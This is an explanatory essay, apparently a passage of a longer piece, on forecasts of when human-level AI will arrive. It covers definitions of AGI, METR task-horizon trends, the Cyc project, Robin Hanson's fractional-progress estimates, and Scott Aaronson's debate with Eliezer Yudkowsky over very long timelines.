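# How long until human-level AI: forecasts for engineering and brain emulation, and the case for very long timelines

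## Two routes to human-level AI, and how a forecast can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work people can do. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years to thousands of years away, and some of the people who predicted centuries or millennia knew the field well. Older forecasters mostly compared engineering a mind by hand, part by part, with copying a human brain into software. Much recent progress has instead come from training large networks on data, which makes the old forecasts harder to check.

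### What counts as human level

When human-level AI arrives depends heavily on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by the researchers, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The research group AI Impacts asks experts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that does superb office work but cannot unblock a drain might pass as AGI, but it clearly falls short of HLMI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) leaves out physical work but sets a higher standard for other tasks. Its "Exceptional AGI" matches or exceeds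 the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues give two explanations for the gap that are hard to reconcile. In their summary, they treat full automation as a later event because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. In their chapter on surveys, they list the same gap as a framing effect, meaning that people answer similar questions differently when the wording changes. If it is a framing effect, much of the gap comes from the questionnaire rather than from a real delay that experts expect, and neither median deserves much trust to the nearest decade.

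A capability can exist inside one company before it reaches widely used products, and affect productivity or employment only later. After American factories adopted electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Forecasting websites need a target specific enough for somebody to judge whether it has been met. Sarma and colleagues think this narrower target probably makes those sites' dates earlier than the dates in expert surveys.

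### Engineering a mind, copying one, training one

The first route is hand-engineered modular AI, in which people design the system's knowledge and its parts (vision, language, planning) separately and then join them. In translation, for example, a programmer enters *red* alongside *rouge* and writes a rule that puts the adjective after the noun, so that "the red car" becomes *la voiture rouge*. The programmer then has to add exceptions for adjectives such as *petit* and *grand*, which usually go before the noun. Somebody else has to connect the language module to the one that recognises cars. Progress on this route is about as fast as people can work out such details and write them down, so a forecaster might look at several decades of it and conclude that the rest will take centuries.

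Whole brain emulation avoids most of that writing. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes scanning a particular person's brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. This requires a great deal of computing power and accurate knowledge of what the brain's components do, but no theory of intelligence, because a working example already exists. Eth argues that much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses, and that emulation is therefore unlikely without nanoscale probes that can observe synapses in a living brain. Forecasting emulation means forecasting progress in instruments and neuroscience, which may advance at a different pace from software.

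A learned system gets to *la voiture rouge* another way. Its designers choose an architecture (how many layers of simple units there are, and how they connect), a body of text, and a training task, typically to predict the next word. Every connection carries a number, called a weight. At each step the training program measures a loss $L$, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. It then adjusts all the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

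$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and the procedure is called gradient descent. Once trained on enough French and English text, the network puts *rouge* after *voiture*. The designers chose the layers, the data and the update rule, but they never wrote a rule for where adjectives go.

Shah and colleagues plan for this kind of system. They restrict their approach to capabilities that large models acquire through gradient descent, and they find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that people still contribute as systems learn more, but that their contribution moves elsewhere, mostly to places the field does not measure. They also suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle whether the recent acceleration reflects a qualitative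 change or larger budgets.

Brain-inspired AI, which Eth calls neuromorphic, borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person's brain. Eth notes that it requires more conceptual understanding than emulation does, but less knowledge of detail. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Artificial neural networks took the idea of many simple connected units from biology, so most learned systems are brain-inspired in a weak sense, and a simulation of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between inspiration and emulation. Eth's "de novo" AGI, for which programmers conceive the algorithms, also covers both the translator with handwritten rules and the trained one. Grouping them may be harmless in a paper about safety, but it makes old forecasts harder to judge, because a person can be right that hand-engineering would take centuries and still be wrong about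 AGI if training produces it first.

### What a forecast states, and how to test one early

Let $T$ be the year in which AGI arrives. A median forecast names the year $m$ for which $P(T \le m) = 0.5$. If someone's median is 2100, AGI arriving in 2035 would not by itself refute them, because they gave half of their probability to the years up to 2100 and the median doesn't specify how they spread it. A probability by a given date is more informative about the near term. If a forecaster gives 10% to AGI by 2040, the forecast can be scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if AGI arrives by then, 0 if it does not), so the penalty is 0.81 if it arrives and 0.01 if it does not. A "no earlier than" date is stricter still, because any earlier arrival refutes it, but it doesn't specify what happens after that date.

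People reading a forecast that AGI is centuries away could see it refuted in their lifetimes but can hardly see it confirmed, because each year without AGI also fits a forecast of fifty years. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate its methods against. Checking a forecast therefore requires evidence from before its due date.

The easiest way to check a forecast is to look at its intermediate predictions, such as what AI would or would not do by 2025. If the forecaster made none, a critic can propose some, but this test is weaker because the forecaster never agreed to them. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They write that either event would require revising the assumptions behind longer timelines.

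A forecast's stated rate of progress can also be checked. The non-profit evaluator METR publishes a task horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In December 2025, it had measured a horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A working month is about 160 hours, or 32 times five, so reaching it would take five doublings, or about 15 months at 89 days each. The trend therefore implies that models will complete month-long tasks in early 2027, which is soon enough to check.

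The claim also has weaknesses. On METR's previous set of tasks the doubling time was 109 days, and at that rate the same five doublings take about 18 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, equivalent to about 107 days of progress at the faster rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, while elsewhere it grows nearly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was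 therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps, so early doublings are poor evidence about later ones.

A rate test also needs agreement on what to measure. In November 2026, two commentators compared *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, with the evidence and reached opposite conclusions. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at real research tasks inside OpenAI and found that the length of task AI completes at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario projected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged events to be several months ahead of the scenario. He relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its central estimate, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is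 Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Both commentators could be right, because Naam measured how reliably AI does ordinary work alone, while Mowshowitz measured how fast a laboratory improves its models with people still directing the research. Naam's material is at least public, whereas Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

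Last, one can test a forecast's premises. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when enough computing power would exist to train transformative AI, and her median was around 2050. That date is still far off, but Sarma and colleagues report that computing and algorithmic efficiency have since grown faster than she assumed, and that updated versions of such models give central estimates around 2030. A failed premise removes the forecaster's reason for a date, though another argument might still support it.

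### What AI could do in late 2026

In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours", so its true horizon could be well above that. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

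Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* cites a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. That score leaves little room for the test to distinguish between stronger models.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover while playing. A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that manages its memory and passes its moves to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with the Standard harness, while other accounts quote 99.9% for the same model on the same day, using a harness with OpenAI's own features. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how an earlier model's score tripled once the harness let it keep its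 reasoning and condense its history. The 62.7% score is the one to use when comparing models from different companies. It may already understate the frontier, since by early December Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

AI models have measured weaknesses in messy work and in judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November update, reports that AI agents working alone succeed 46% of the time on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. So on real research inside OpenAI, the 50% horizon is a few hours at most, far below METR's 16. Success rates also vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. On judgment, Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked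 models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats his remark as a claim that the AGI era has begun. Entrepreneur's contributor thinks OpenAI stopped short of claiming this, and attributes the flat statement that "AGI has arrived" to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Astra scored close to the maximum on ARC Prize's benchmark with the more generous harness, but ARC Prize denies that this proves AGI, because closed puzzle worlds leave out most of the complexity of the real one. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick prefers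 the term "jagged AGI", for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. There is no agreed test to settle the matter, and people who accept the same scores can still disagree about whether AGI is here, depending on whether they require it to do most work or every task.

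## Cyc, Robin Hanson and the cost of building intelligence by hand

Cyc is probably the longest attempt to engineer a mind by hand. The computer scientist Doug Lenat started it in 1984 and worked on it until he died in 2023. He wanted to write down common sense as logical rules that a computer could reason with. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) retells a story he loved about a 1980s computer program that diagnosed his Chevy with measles. The program could match reddish spots to a disease, but nobody had programmed in the fact that cars don't fall ill.

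Encyclopedias don't mention this sort of thing either, because their writers assume readers know it. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples. You have to be awake to eat. You can't remember events that haven't happened yet. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, you get two lumps, but if you cut a table in half, you don't get two tables.

### How Cyc reasons

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a small case. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a critic of language models.) A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Answering this by logic takes six rules:

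- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

In logical notation the first rule is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{Person}(x) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y)\big) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)$$

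where $x$ stands for the parent and $y$ for the child. The program begins by assuming the opposite of what it hopes to show, namely that the parent is not smiling. It then combines statements two at a time. The daughter is the parent's child, so the parent loves her. The parent saw her walk, and she had never walked before, so the parent knows that someone they love has accomplished something significant. The parent is therefore happy, and therefore smiling. This contradicts the assumption, so the program rejects the assumption and answers yes. Anyone who asks why can read the chain of steps.

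The deductions are sound, but the rules are only true by default, since some parents don't love their children. So the program produces a strong argument rather than a proof, and the argument weakens as the chain grows. If each of ten steps holds 95% of the time and the exceptions are independent, the conclusion holds about 60% of the time. Cyc also attaches rules to contexts, because the rule that you can see people's noses but not their hearts fails during heart surgery, and a story about vampires needs its own rules.

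Lenat would have preferred to let a program learn all this, but he thought it couldn't get started. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader knows that "they" are the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not settle such questions, but a little knowledge of police and demonstrators makes them trivial. A program would therefore need common sense before it could acquire it by reading. He planned to write about a million rules by hand, after which he expected the program to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s.

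### The estimate and the bill

In *CYC*, the first published plan, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) based their estimate on a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. They assumed that a lightly trained worker could encode one paragraph a day, which comes to about 150 person-years at 200 working days a year. They gave themselves roughly a decade. In autumn 1985 each new article still required dozens of new common-sense concepts, but they guessed that this would fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. Later accounts also credit Lenat with a 1986 estimate of 250,000 rules, but they disagree about the person-years required (350 in one, at least 1,000 in another), so the 1985 calculation is the better baseline.

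Lenat reported that by 1995 the project had used a person-century of work and contained about a million handwritten rules. By 2023 it contained tens of millions and had used 2,000 person-years, about thirteen times the 1985 figure of 150. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions and $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion. Comparing the person-years is a little unfair to Lenat, because the 1985 figure covered only the workers entering data and left out the slower groundwork by his own team. The project's goal also changed. Cyc now looks up most encyclopedic facts elsewhere, and its handwritten assertions are mainly general rules.

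The figures also allow a rough check of Lenat's theory that a larger knowledge base would be easier to extend. One million rules in 100 person-years is 10,000 per person-year, and thirty million in 2,000 is 15,000. So output per person rose by about half over four decades, even with tools that used Cyc's existing knowledge to help its staff generalise new rules and catch contradictions. Lenat fairly warned that the number of assertions is a poor measure, since one good general rule can replace a million specific ones. For example, to tell Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, the team pointed it to the Linnaean classification of living things and added a single rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one belongs to the other. This saved about a hundred million separate statements. Still, if the theory were right, one would expect much more than a 50% improvement. Lenat and Marcus also report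 that larger teams generally got less done in total, because the work lost coherence.

Reasoning is also very slow in a logic expressive enough for ordinary sentences, so Cyc's engineers added specialised reasoners that take shortcuts on particular kinds of problem. One stores in advance every chain of places inside other places, so Cyc can tell immediately that Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general theorem prover remained available as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that it had timed out on over a million queries in a row and switched it off. Cyc's speed, like its knowledge, depended on people adding to the system piece by piece.

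In 1995, Cyc prototypes could search personnel tables for people listed as hired before they were born, and fill in a table from databases whose layout the user didn't know. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long within seconds, with a source for every fact. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that, after 31 years, Cyc's makers considered it ready for use. But most of the evidence comes from Lenat and his company, Cycorp, and Cyc has no known public benchmark results that would allow a comparison with other systems. Liu concludes that the project failed, since the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

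Others draw a milder lesson. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's lukewarm reception outside Cycorp and suggests that its closed code may be partly to blame. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus doesn't expect anyone to replace language models with Cyc, but he thinks somebody still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense. He may be right, but Lenat made one optimistic and one pessimistic forecast, and both failed. He expected handwritten knowledge to start a self-sustaining process within about ten years, and he wrote in 1995 that the technologies for machine learning and language understanding "would probably never scale up".

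### Hanson asks how far the field has come

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, left graduate school in physics after reading about impressive AI demonstrations in 1983, and spent nine years in AI research. He later decided that the demonstrations had misled him. In 2012 he tried a different way of judging how far away human-level AI was, now called a fractional progress estimate. You ask an experienced researcher what fraction of the way to human-level ability their subfield has come in the last twenty years, and extrapolate. Hanson's answer for the areas he knew was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

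If a field covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in $t$ years and continues at the same rate, the whole journey takes $t/f$ years, and the time remaining is

$$R = \frac{t}{f} - t$$

With $t = 20$, an answer of 10% gives a total of 200 years and an answer of 5% gives 400. Hanson gave the same range in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, writing that half of AI's subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates. He expected a broadly capable AI to take longer, since it probably needs most of those abilities together.

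| Share covered in 20 years | Whole journey (years) | Still to go (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 980 |
| 4% | 500 | 480 |
| 5% | 400 | 380 |
| 6% | 333 | 313 |
| 10% | 200 | 180 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 |
| One third | 60 | 40 |

I doubt any researcher can tell whether their field has covered 4% of the distance or 6%, yet the forecasts based on those two estimates differ by 167 years.

Hanson put the question to about 15 AI researchers between 2012 and 2017. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) extrapolated their answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392. The figure is less precise than it looks. A single round answer of 5% in 2012 is enough to produce it, because that answer leaves 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

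AI Impacts also asked machine learning researchers nearly the same question in its own 2016 survey. The median of the 107 usable answers was 36 years, or 2056. The two surveys' estimates differ by a factor of ten.

Experience explains part of this gap. Hanson only asked people with at least twenty years in their subfield. The 2016 survey had eight such people, and their median was 142 years, compared with 86 for the 38 people with at least ten years of experience and 24 for the 69 with less than ten. The choice of subfields may also matter, because Hanson's sample included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named. With eight people in the 2016 group and about fifteen in Hanson's, some of the remaining gap between 142 and 372 years could easily be chance.

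Experience may have this effect because newcomers haven't seen earlier excitement fade and so overrate recent progress. Or progress may have sped up, so that veterans average the recent faster years with many slow ones. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating. Of the nine people who answered this question for Hanson, only four said so, while three saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown.

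Suppose a field must cover 100 units to reach human level, and that it covered 2 in its first decade, 4 in its second and 8 in its third. A researcher who has worked in the field for the last two decades has seen 12 units of progress and, with 86 left, extrapolates to another 143 years. A colleague who arrived ten years ago has seen 8 units and extrapolates to 108. If the pace keeps doubling every decade, the field will finish in about 26 years. If it stays at 8 units a decade, the newcomer is right. Both describe past progress accurately, but the answer depends on the future pace, which neither has observed.

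### The growth hidden in the sum

A second objection is that past progress may have depended partly on growth in the computing power available to AI researchers, which rose something like a thousandfold between 1992 and 2012. If that growth helped to produce the 5%, then extrapolating the 5% also extrapolates the growth. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years and budgets grow with a world economy expanding at 3.5% a year, then after 372 years the computation available for one training run would be more than $10^{53}$ times larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation), so a training run at the end of the forecast would use over $10^{76}$ FLOP.

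No ordinary computer on Earth could do this much computation, even if it were powered by all the sunlight the planet has ever received. The amount also vastly exceeds estimates of all the computation nervous systems did during the evolution that led to humans. It is hard to believe that AI needs so much, so researchers' percentages probably don't rise in a straight line. The 142-year estimate implies around $10^{43}$ or $10^{44}$ FLOP, which is still enormous but easier to defend.

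Hanson can't easily ignore this objection, because he has suggested that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms by letting people try more of them. Someone could ignore it if they thought that ideas were the bottleneck and arrived at a steady rate whatever the hardware. Hanson has also measured the remaining progress in doublings of the economy instead of years. Three centuries at one doubling every fifteen years is twenty doublings. If brain emulations arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the last ten doublings would take ten months. His "centuries" therefore stood for an amount of growth, which could in principle happen much faster.

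### Specialised pieces and the bitter lesson

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for the idea of smart contracts, argued in 2011 that people had been transferring intelligence to machines in small pieces for centuries. Mechanical calculators took over arithmetic, vacuum tubes took over Boolean logic, and later computers took over accounting and typesetting. Each piece had its own period of rapid growth, but intelligence in general did not. He also expected specialised machines to outcompete a general one, for the same reason that specialised workers outproduce people who do everything themselves. He gave no date for human-level AI and doubted that general intelligence was a coherent goal.

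Szabo's history is fair, and specialised software still does arithmetic with far less computation than a language model. His account of machine learning has held up less well, because language models have since learned a great deal from text without a simulator. He thought that programs could learn about the world only as far as people could simulate it for them, and that a text such as Wikipedia was nearly meaningless to a computer. Language models can also write and operate specialised programs, so general and specialised machines need not compete in the way he supposed.

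Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the broader case against building intelligence by hand in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first but later holds the program back. Eventually somebody overtakes it with a general method, based on search or learning, that improves as computation gets cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is a generalisation from history, and it can be overstated, since people still design the training. But it fits Cyc well, and it points to a serious weakness in Hanson's survey. His respondents were judging the pace of the methods they knew, and a change of method can make that pace irrelevant. Hanson published his estimate in August 2012. Within two months, a neural network called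 AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

### Hanson's replies

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson said that AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He says he has seen excitement about new methods before, and each earlier boom had astonishing demonstrations. In the 1960s, people thought a machine able to play chess could do anything. He trusts long-serving researchers over newcomers because they can list the simplifying assumptions behind a result such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He distrusts researchers' direct estimates of forty or fifty years because the same people give much later dates when asked about job losses.

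Hanson also thinks innovation mostly comes in small steps. Suppose the average wait for AGI is 200 years. If it is equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance is 0.5% a year and nearly 10% over twenty years. If it instead requires a hundred independent steps averaging two years each, the mean is still 200 years but the standard deviation is only 20, and arrival within a few decades is practically impossible. Hanson believes AI is closer to the second case. He supports this with evidence that the most-cited papers in every academic field account for a fairly small share of all citations, and with his view that intelligence consists of many tools, most of them not very general.

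The argument depends on the steps being independent. If one training method improves translation, programming and tutoring together, the steps are not separate, and many of them can be completed at once. Citation counts could miss this, because many small papers may contribute to a single method. Hanson said he would be swayed by examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and learned systems are at least a candidate.

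Hanson's belief that the mind has many hidden tools also explains his interest in emulation. If a mind contains far more tools than introspection reveals, writing them all out will take centuries, whereas copying a brain would copy them too. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he says emulation is "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first, though his survey did not measure progress towards emulation.

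In the same piece he gives a median of roughly 2150 for human-level AI, with wide uncertainty, and says he is "pretty sure" that it won't come within thirty years. The piece is undated, but its examples of current AI are GPT-3 and DALL-E, so it is probably from around 2022, and the thirty years would end in the early 2050s. These forecasts are earlier than the 2392 from his survey, and much easier to refute. His main evidence is now economic. The world pays human workers far more than it pays for AI, and AI's share has been rising very slowly. This share would probably give a late warning of human-level AI, given how long factories took to benefit from electricity.

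### The subfields, checked in 2026

If progress is linear, a subfield that covered 5% of the distance in twenty years would cover another 3.5% in the fourteen years from 2012 to 2026, and one that covered 10% would cover another 7%. One can check whether progress has been that small in each of the seven or eight subfields Hanson's respondents named (the number depends on whether constraint satisfaction and constraint reasoning are counted separately).

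**Natural language processing** has progressed far more. Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators is a Winograd schema, a type of puzzle that researchers later turned into a test of common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including Marcus, report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that language models passed 90% accuracy by 2019. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model read the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in ordinary language and wrote proofs that earned a gold-medal score. Language models still make things up, as Lenat and Marcus complained in 2023, but the field has clearly covered much more than 3.5% of the remaining distance.

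**Computer-assisted training** has been tested in a good recent trial. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from a well-designed class. The trial did not compare the AI with a skilled human tutor working one to one, which would be a stricter test of whether it teaches at human level.

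**Constraint satisfaction and constraint reasoning** are hard to score because the answer depends on which task one picks. When Hanson asked his question, software could already solve scheduling problems too large for any unaided person, so the remaining gap to human level must have been in something else, perhaps in turning a messy situation into a well-posed problem. Language models now do some of that.

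**Analogical reasoning** has no agreed test either. The closest result is probably GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, because players of the benchmark's games have to apply what they discover in later levels. That score is well short of full marks but much higher than one would expect from a few percent of progress.

Knowledge representation took a direction that most of its researchers didn't choose. Cyc can show the source of each statement it holds. A language model answers a much wider range of questions, but its knowledge is stored in billions of weights that nobody can read off as a list of facts. Lenat required a system to explain its answers down to their sources, and by that standard the problem remains open. But machine learning has done more to get machines to use everyday knowledge than four decades of writing it by hand did.

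AI is weaker at **early human vision**. On *BabyVision* (2026), a benchmark of basic visual tasks that need little language, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% in January 2026, while adults averaged 94.1%. The model could write mathematical proofs but made mistakes about pictures that small children get right. Newer models may have closed some of the gap with adults.

Robotic grasping has improved, but people still handle the difficult cases. In May 2025 Amazon said that Vulcan, its warehouse robot with a sense of touch, could handle about 75% of the types of item the company stocks. The figure is Amazon's own and comes from a warehouse designed around the work, and a cluttered kitchen would be harder.

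Hanson's straight-line forecast ran for centuries but failed within fourteen years, most clearly for language. His other claim, that a broadly capable AI needs most of these abilities together, has held up better, because vision and grasping lag behind and a machine without them doesn't meet the strictest definitions of human level. The survey's estimates may even have been right for the methods its respondents were using. Cyc suggests that building intelligence by hand really is that slow, but most of the field has switched to training, so there may never be enough further work of that kind to test this.

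## Scott Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, guessed an even longer time than the centuries Hanson had calculated, and was open that his figure was only an impression. He gave it in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* had predicted that by about 2045, advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people upload their brains to computers and live forever.

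### The 2008 essay

Aaronson accepted that the laws of physics allow all this. His post gave five reasons why he hadn't chosen to spend his life worrying about it, and only the last led to a figure.

Aaronson began by comparing human-level AI to P versus NP, the great open question in his own field, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Much easier questions that probably have to be answered before P versus NP were still open, and he thought the same was true of human-level AI, so he didn't spend his life on either. Researchers who work near such problems learn to look for the easier question and to hedge when asked how long the original will take. Mathematicians did eventually prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the best of the earlier ones couldn't say anything useful about how far away the proof was, and this reasoning favors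 giving no date for human-level AI at all.

Aaronson also thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. He didn't claim to know what might make brain uploading look foolish, but he asked whether anyone could name a pre-1950 forecast about the 21st century that didn't now seem mostly quaint. He applied the same doubt to quantum computers. But people can abandon a goal and still get the result. Most AI researchers gave up on writing down common sense by hand, and machines acquired a good deal of it anyway.

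Aaronson gave two more reasons, which concerned his own priorities. He thought other people were already saying what was worth saying about the Singularity, and he was wary of predictions of a glorious future because of the Doomsday Argument, a statistical argument that humanity is probably not at the very start of a long and populous history.

That left Aaronson with his own experience of AI research as a guide. At 12 he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, but got stuck on the subroutine for understanding the question. At Cornell he programmed football-playing robots, which taught him how to make robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. He started his doctorate at Berkeley in machine learning, which seemed to him to be making exciting progress but to have a long way to go before it repeated a billion years of evolution. If forced to guess when human-level AI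 would arrive, he would say "many more centuries or millennia", with "the obvious potential for black swans along the way".

Aaronson's first draft included the phrase about black swans, but he cut it because he thought it might confuse people. A reader, Michael Vassar, then objected that people have achieved only a few goals through centuries of steady progress and essentially none through millennia of it. Aaronson put the phrase back and explained that his guess assumed no event would change "the whole terms of the question", which he called far from a safe assumption.

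Aaronson's guess, as he qualified it, was about how long AI would take if there were no black swans, meaning unexpected events. The success of large trained networks was arguably a black swan, in which case the guess was never tested. But any early arrival of AI could be counted as a black swan, which makes the guess hard to refute. It is also less useful for planning, because Aaronson didn't say how likely black swans are.

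### Is ignorance evidence of distance?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already warning about the dangers of superhuman AI, replied in the comments. He agreed that nobody could time AI, because it depended on basic discoveries, but argued that this was different from knowing it was far off. Astronomers understand what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen well enough to know there probably isn't a clever shortcut, but nobody understood intelligence that well. AI feels hard to anyone who doesn't know how to build it, and Yudkowsky thought Aaronson had mistaken this feeling for information about how far off it was. Flight and atomic energy, he wrote, had looked fifty years off or impossible both a century and five years before they were achieved.

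Aaronson doubted the historical account of the atomic bomb, saying that physicists in the 1930s saw fairly quickly that a bomb was feasible, but only by turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory. He was less sure about the history of flight. He also said he wasn't claiming much positive knowledge about how difficult AI is, and had only offered a probabilistic guess.

Both men had a point, and a small calculation shows where they differed. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that AI is twenty years away or more than a century away. If it were twenty years away, experts would see a route to it with probability $s$. If it were more than a century away, they would see none. On learning that experts see no route, the person should revise the probability of the nearer date to

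$$P(\text{near} \mid \text{no route}) = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If experts usually see things coming, say $s = 0.9$, the probability falls from 50% to 9%. With $s = 0.1$, it falls only to 47%. $s$ is high in Aaronson's example of the atomic physicists and low in Yudkowsky's examples. But Yudkowsky chose only things that did arrive, and many inventions that looked fifty years off in 1950 still do. Yudkowsky's reply removes a reason for thinking AI was far off, unless someone can argue that $s$ is high for AI, but it doesn't show that AI was near.

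Aaronson thought most of the disagreement lay in Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key". He saw AI as a problem like cancer or climate change, with "a million little keys" that open doors onto more little keys. This resembles Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many separate tools. Another reader, William Newman, made a good case against this view. Judging from the number of genes that shape a baby's brain, he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a baby would be no more complicated to design than the Unix operating system. Engineers had usually found such designs within about a decade of getting affordable hardware. He thought hardware to match the brain might be affordable within ten years, so the design might follow by the late 2020s. Newman was forecasting a system that learns, whereas Aaronson's guess didn't distinguish between routes to human-level AI.

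### Uncertainty in the exponent

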